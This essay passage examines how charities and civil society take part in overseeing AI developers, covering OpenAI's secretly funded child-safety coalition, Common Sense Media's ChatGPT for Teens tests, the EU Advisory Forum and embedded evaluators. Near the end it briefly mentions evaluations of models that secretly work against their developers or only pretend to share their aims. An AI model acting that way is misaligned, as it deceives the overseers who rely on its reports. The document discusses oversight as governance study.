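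In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required developers to estimate users' ages and undergo independent safety audits, and it would have banned advertising aimed at children. Common Sense Media gave up its proposal to keep minors away from chatbots capable of erotic conversation, as well as the private right of action, which would have let people sue companies themselves. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general would have enforced the merged measure instead.

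Other advocates complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI. Common Sense Media told KQED that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country. The compromise can be explained without money, since two rival measures might have split the vote and the merged measure went further than OpenAI's own. But on 17 March the American privacy group EPIC (2026) announced that it had joined other organisations in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it limited families' ability to sue.

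The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition made its public debut on the same day, with 14 organisations listed as members. The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, then reported that OpenAI funded it entirely. Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, relays the details:

- Three OpenAI lawyers had set up the campaign committee on 8 January.
- E-mails to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in a small notice, required by law, on an attached flyer.
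- By March the notice had gone. The coalition's homepage and membership page did not mention OpenAI either.

Zukas's hostile commentary deserves some caution because he writes for a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get round age checks. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* repeats the Standard's main findings and adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act.

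Two of the 14 organisations left after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third said it first heard of the connection from the Standard. One non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out before joining and declined. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that Golin did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for dealing with children. The other 11 organisations may have known about the funding, or may have supported the policies regardless of who paid for the campaign.

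According to the French article *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, coalition members and an OpenAI executive told the Standard that they were fighting for the country's strictest law on children's safety with AI. That is a reason to support the law, but it doesn't explain why the e-mails didn't name the funder. OpenAI could have added that it had publicly supported the act since January, so an attentive reader might have suspected its involvement. The company did not respond to Gizmodo's questions.

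None of these accounts claims that OpenAI paid the 14 organisations for their support. A rule against accepting developers' money would therefore not have protected them, but naming OpenAI at the top of the first e-mail probably would have. The omission also affected how outsiders saw the campaign. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, summarising a local television report, describes OpenAI as "joining forces with" the coalition, as if the group had existed independently of the company.

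This was a campaign for a law, so it isn't direct evidence about red-teaming or advisory councils. But a charity that tests a chatbot could face the same problem if the developer names the charity in a system card. The charity should settle beforehand how the developer may describe its role.

### Chayn offers its advice openly

Chayn, a charity led by survivors of gender-based violence, includes advice to technology companies among its services. It offers to review products and policies using what it has learned from survivors, and to help staff recognise secondary trauma. A company can also give its users access to Bloom, Chayn's free platform for recovering from abuse.

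Chayn's longest publicly documented partnership is a five-year one with the dating app Bumble. Chayn reviewed the app's policies, design and procedures for reporting abuse, drawing on interviews with survivors and surveys of staff, and gave monthly training. Survivors' knowledge influenced the product over several years, which few consultations with AI developers have achieved.

In its public description of these services, Chayn doesn't list prices or say how much Bumble paid, if anything. It also doesn't say there whether it may criticise a client in public or how much of its income it will accept from one company. Its contracts may cover all of this, but a survivor deciding whether to trust Chayn's opinion of Bumble can't check.

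The lack of published terms matters less for advice than it would for an assessment. Bumble can judge for itself whether Chayn's suggestions improve the app, and an adviser that is friendly with the company still helps people if it gets a reporting form fixed. METR's readers can't inspect the models themselves, so they rely on its verdict. An organisation could reasonably advise one developer for a fee and assess another, but it shouldn't advise a company for five years and then certify that its product is safe.

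### Five ways to separate money from influence

A charity and a developer could combine several of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, whatever the findings | Praise earns no more than criticism | The developer decides whether to hire the same people again |
| Payment to the organisation | The charity can fund cover and supervision, and choose its own delegate | The charity may come to depend on the contract |
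| Pooled fund run by a third party | A single developer can't pick the recipients or cut off a critic's money | Developers can stop contributing, and they still control access |
| Public allowances | Participants don't owe their income to the developer | Taxpayers cover a company's costs, and officials decide whom to fund |
| Published contracts | Outsiders can see the fee and any limits on criticism | A bad term remains in force after everyone has read it |

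Fixed fees are already common in research. The Korean red-teamers, for example, kept their $38 even if they stopped early. To address the problem of repeat invitations, a developer could hire an organisation for three years and agree not to cancel the contract over what it reports. The developer might then be stuck with an organisation that does poor work, so the contract would need a quality standard that doesn't depend on whether the developer likes the findings.

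Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports modeling the evaluation field on larger, established industries. Financial auditing is an obvious candidate. Although companies pay their own auditors, law and professional rules restrict what else an auditor may sell to the same client, and no comparable rules protect a charity that red-teams a chatbot.

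Paying an organisation has a precedent in Philadelphia, where the neighbourhood federation had a paid contract but could still hold back the city's plans. Most charities advising AI developers have no such power. A charity can limit its dependence by capping the share of its income that comes from developers. With a 10% cap, the charity with an income of $200,000 could accept $20,000 a year, enough for about 390 hours of testing at $51 an hour. It would hardly need more, and it could survive losing the contract.

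Funders have tried versions of the pooled fund in research. One grant call described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* draws on several funders, including Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Recipients of Google.org's money must release their code under an open licence within three months. Applicants who refuse this condition can still receive money from the other funders.

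In November 2026 OpenAI also pledged $2 million to a shared scheme, an international research network on children and AI, as announced in its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. These are good terms, but it's too early to know how they work in practice. They protect researchers who study AI's effects on children, but a helpline that wants to try an unreleased chatbot would still need the developer's permission.

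A pooled fund also needs managers who don't answer to the company. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, would be a poor choice. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a site critical of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation has subpoenaed non-profit critics in litigation linked to OpenAI's restructuring. Groups it has subpoenaed might well hesitate to apply to it for a grant.

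Public money paid for participation in Philadelphia. The nearest equivalent in AI is METR's European contract, but that pays for technical help for a regulator. No government appears to pay a standing allowance to charities that advise developers. A government could do so and recover the cost through a levy on the developers, which would answer the objection about taxpayers. But the charities would then worry about offending the government, a serious problem for any group that also campaigns against the state's use of AI.

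Only parts of these contracts are public. METR disclosed the silent exit and the redaction rights in its pilot, so readers can take them into account. But *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR also assigns information about its funding and its relationships with developers to one of six confidentiality levels according to its sensitivity. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a contract may reveal that an unreleased model exists. A developer could remove the model's name and still publish the fee, the length of the agreement, who can end it, what the charity may say in public and how the company may use the charity's name. Publishing these terms would put very little burden on the developer, and a charity could ask for this even when it works unpaid.

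## Do processes run outside the company do better?

Even under a fair contract, the developer still decides whom to invite and what to ask them. In several other processes, the company does not fully control those decisions. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens in 2026 without needing an invitation. The European Union's AI Act created an Advisory Forum and requires it to include civil society. In Britain, researchers and campaigners convened panels of ordinary citizens. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which gives the evaluators more access, but the companies still choose them.

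| Process | Who selects participants | Who sets the agenda | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's council or consultation | The developer | Mostly the developer | The developer or the participants |
| Common Sense Media's test | The testers | The testers | Philanthropists and industry, including the OpenAI Foundation |
| EU Advisory Forum | The European Commission | Mostly the Commission and member states | The Act makes no provision for paying members |
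| British citizens' panels | The organisers | The organisers and members | Members' pay is unclear |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The evaluators, within a scope they agree with the developer | The developer or the evaluators' donors |

None of these processes gives developers a general duty to respond to the input they receive. Before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, more than 40 signatories, mostly from civil society, called for a duty to respond, open selection and dedicated funding. Their letter appears in Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*.

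### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings that switch on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing teen accounts since July, so it had a baseline. Researchers posing as teenagers then put the same prompts to accounts in the new mode until 28 September, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. They ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch.

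Three child and adolescent psychiatrists read the institute's 390 mental-health prompts beforehand and chose 201 to which a chatbot should respond by pointing the user to help. The results changed after the launch:

| What the reply did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave either of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
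| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed almost as many warranted referrals before the launch as after it, and the difference of about six prompts could easily be chance. The institute's summary emphasises only the later figure, which was more than one in four. The drop in replies that named a hotline was larger but very uneven across topics. The share fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

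The institute's reviewers judged much of the advice clinically sound, and ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But the institute gave it its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", for everyone under 18. ChatGPT had fallen below a 95% threshold for responding to crises in three of the five categories of severe harm. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the institute sets such thresholds itself, using clinical guidance and expert advice. OpenAI's paper on red-teaming had called for outsiders to specify thresholds, but the company doesn't have to accept this one.

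The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new settings may not explain the differences. It also acknowledges that all the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area and that it did not calculate how often its scorers agreed.

### Why no alert arrived

OpenAI's main objection concerned parental alerts, which go only to parents who have linked an account to their teenager's. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between a few minutes and an hour. No alerts arrived, while two accounts that the institute had used for weeks received four alerts between them. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

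OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors and offered a different explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. It later added this to its help pages. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not publish the number in each group. The older accounts can't settle the question because they had a long history and had presumably also been linked for weeks. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that OpenAI had confirmed before the tests that the features were live. That could be true even if each new link took three hours to start working.

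Testers also can't tell why an alert to a parent didn't arrive. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The software may have missed the conversations, or an employee may have decided against sending an alert. OpenAI also suggested that a technical fault might have delayed messages. Each of these would need a different remedy.

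OpenAI could presumably check its records for the test accounts, but four weeks later it still said only that most of the testing "may have" finished before parental controls were fully active (Marketplace, *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). That objection doesn't affect the hotline results, since ChatGPT can give a hotline number whether or not a parent has linked an account.

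The institute asked OpenAI to give independent evaluators access before and after release, share data with them and disclose its internal assessments. It can't compel the company to do so, but its findings may matter more once a new state law takes effect. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that California's Adam's Law will take effect in July 2027. Common Sense Media sponsored the law and OpenAI endorsed it. The institute says ChatGPT failed tests related to the law's requirements on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks.

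### Who was missing from the test

When the institute launched in May, Common Sense Media (2026) listed Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the institute's funders, alongside several philanthropists. The OpenAI Foundation's money did not prevent the harsh rating, but Anthropic makes a competing chatbot, so readers may also wonder about bias against OpenAI. The institute controls its own standards and results and bars funders' current employees from its advisory board. Common Sense Media has also published risks it found in Anthropic's Claude.

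Testers who need a developer's help may have less freedom to publish. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access the public did not have, including to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account. Common Sense Media needed no approval, but it had to infer how the alerts worked from what reached an inbox.

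The institute's test did little to include the people it was about. Psychiatrists, a paediatrician and child-development experts reviewed the replies, and the report mentions no teenagers among the reviewers. A tester posing as a 14-year-old with an abusive father told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him, yet the institute counted the absence of an alert as a failure. It also wants alerts to include more detail about the conversation. Weinberger's warning about alerts that expose a teenager to a family she doesn't trust applies here, and a panel of young people might have judged the 14-year-old's conversation differently.

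Outside testing also usually comes late. Common Sense Media's report appeared seven weeks after OpenAI announced the teen version. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, drew on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events. It found that these events let the public evaluate only systems that companies had already built. Singh and colleagues see some value in such events because they teach people how models fail, but argue that red-teamers should also examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that will use it. An outsider with a test account can't examine much of the organisation.

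### Thirty-six non-profits among 174 members

The European Commission can't abolish the AI Act's Advisory Forum without a change in the law, whereas a company can abolish its own advisory council, as Google did within nine days. Article 67 of the Act requires a forum to be set up to advise the Commission and the AI Board, on which member states sit. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a member of the forum, describes it as the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society in applying the Act.

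The legal guarantee did not ensure that the Forum met in time to influence important decisions. Applications closed in September 2025, but selecting the members took until June 2026, when the Forum came into being. Meanwhile, officials worked on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk uses of AI, and on the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. In April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers complained in EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that discussion of the Omnibus had been limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry.

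The Act calls for a balanced membership, but only 36 of the 174 members (21%) represent organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL, which campaigns for a stronger civil-society voice, treats these 36 as representing groups that defend rights and the public interest. The number that do so could be smaller, since trade associations are often non-profits too. In a two-hour meeting of the whole Forum, each member would have about 41 seconds to speak, so smaller working groups will probably do much of the work. In July 2026 the Forum still had no rules of procedure and no co-chairs.

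Under Article 67 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission appoints the Forum's members, and the Forum prepares opinions when the Commission or the Board requests them. The Forum must also publish a yearly report, whereas OpenAI's well-being council has no known right to publish. But neither the Commission nor the Board has to explain why it rejects the Forum's advice. A small charity without other funding would find it hard to take part, as it would if a developer invited it without pay. Because the Forum advises regulators rather than companies, its advice will usually affect a model only if officials turn it into rules or guidance.

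### A librarian, a carer and a wargamer

Citizens' panels can include people who would never apply for a seat in Brussels. The People's Panel on AI met alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Some of its members later joined the public advisory panel of Public Voices in AI, a project of the research programme Responsible AI UK. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts*, five advisory panel members describe their work between 2024 and 2025. They are a retired librarian who now works in a café, a full-time carer, a housewife, a consultant wargamer and a technical manager at a water-heating company.

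Other panel members had taken part in public events on AI run by the Royal Academy of Engineering, or had advised on AI in healthcare as patients. Recruiting experienced people saves time, and the panel had a year to learn more. But people who come back for another exercise probably care more about the subject than most people do. The panel was varied, but it was too small and too experienced to be statistically representative, and its members had no mandate from their communities.

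The panel could ask broader questions than participants in OpenAI's consultation, who ranked replies to prompts the company had written. Panel members worried about schools adopting AI without enough thought for young learners, and some chose not to own a smartphone. They argued that people have a real choice about AI only if they can decline to take part.

The five members don't mention whether anyone paid them, or whether the carer received help paying for replacement care. They helped researchers design a cartoon strip explaining AI, but they name no developer that changed a model or policy because of the panel. No such effect is known for the People's Panel either. Anthropic's 2023 consultation had a clearer effect. Anthropic adopted one principle on disability rights for Claude, which it could do because it also trained the model. A panel outside the company can choose better questions,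 but it needs someone inside to act on the answers.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Embedded evaluators work closer to the people who make decisions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models in training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. That would let them examine the organisation as well as the model, as Singh and colleagues recommended.

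Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive such access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Their assignments vary considerably:

| Evaluator | Company | Assignment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
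| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations, red-teaming and tests of safeguards | Still at an early stage |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR | OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one training run |
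| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has the strongest terms at Anthropic. Its six staff there have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it conceals. METR had much less freedom when it published its June evaluation of OpenAI's model.

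OpenAI's terms give assessors less access than Altman's promise implied. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi, a largely sympathetic commentator, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that they can't read the company's internal Slack messages. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled seeing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) raises similar objections, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

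OpenAI says its protocols balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and describes these assessments as a first phase. The assessors also have some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

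Embedded evaluators can still depend on the company for money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, while non-profits in its pilots would use their own money. METR, for instance, takes no fee from developers. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. That rule would exclude some consultancies, but a helpline could easily meet it.

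### Could a helpline qualify?

METR and SecureBio are non-profits, so civil society, broadly defined, already takes part. But developers selected them for their technical skills. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes recognising when an evaluation has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. A youth helpline may be more independent than Accenture, but it would probably lack that expertise.

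The expertise condition makes sense for the work these evaluators do, but none of their assignments is specifically about children, mental health or discrimination. SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report because it knows about biological threats, and a charity could take part in a similar way. For example, a youth organisation could review a developer's tests for users under 18 without access to the model's code. The developer would still have to invite it and, under terms like SecureBio's current ones, give it permission to publish.

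A charity could also work with a technical evaluator. Common Sense Media's institute lists Transluce among its partners, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes staff working at OpenAI's offices. The pilot covers behaviour such as deception and manipulation, but not parental alerts. With a wider assignment, Transluce could check when each test account was linked, whether the software flagged the account's messages, and whether an employee decided not to alert the parent. Testers wrote all the conversations in this dispute, so the privacy concerns that would justify keeping evaluators out of real teenagers' conversations don't apply.
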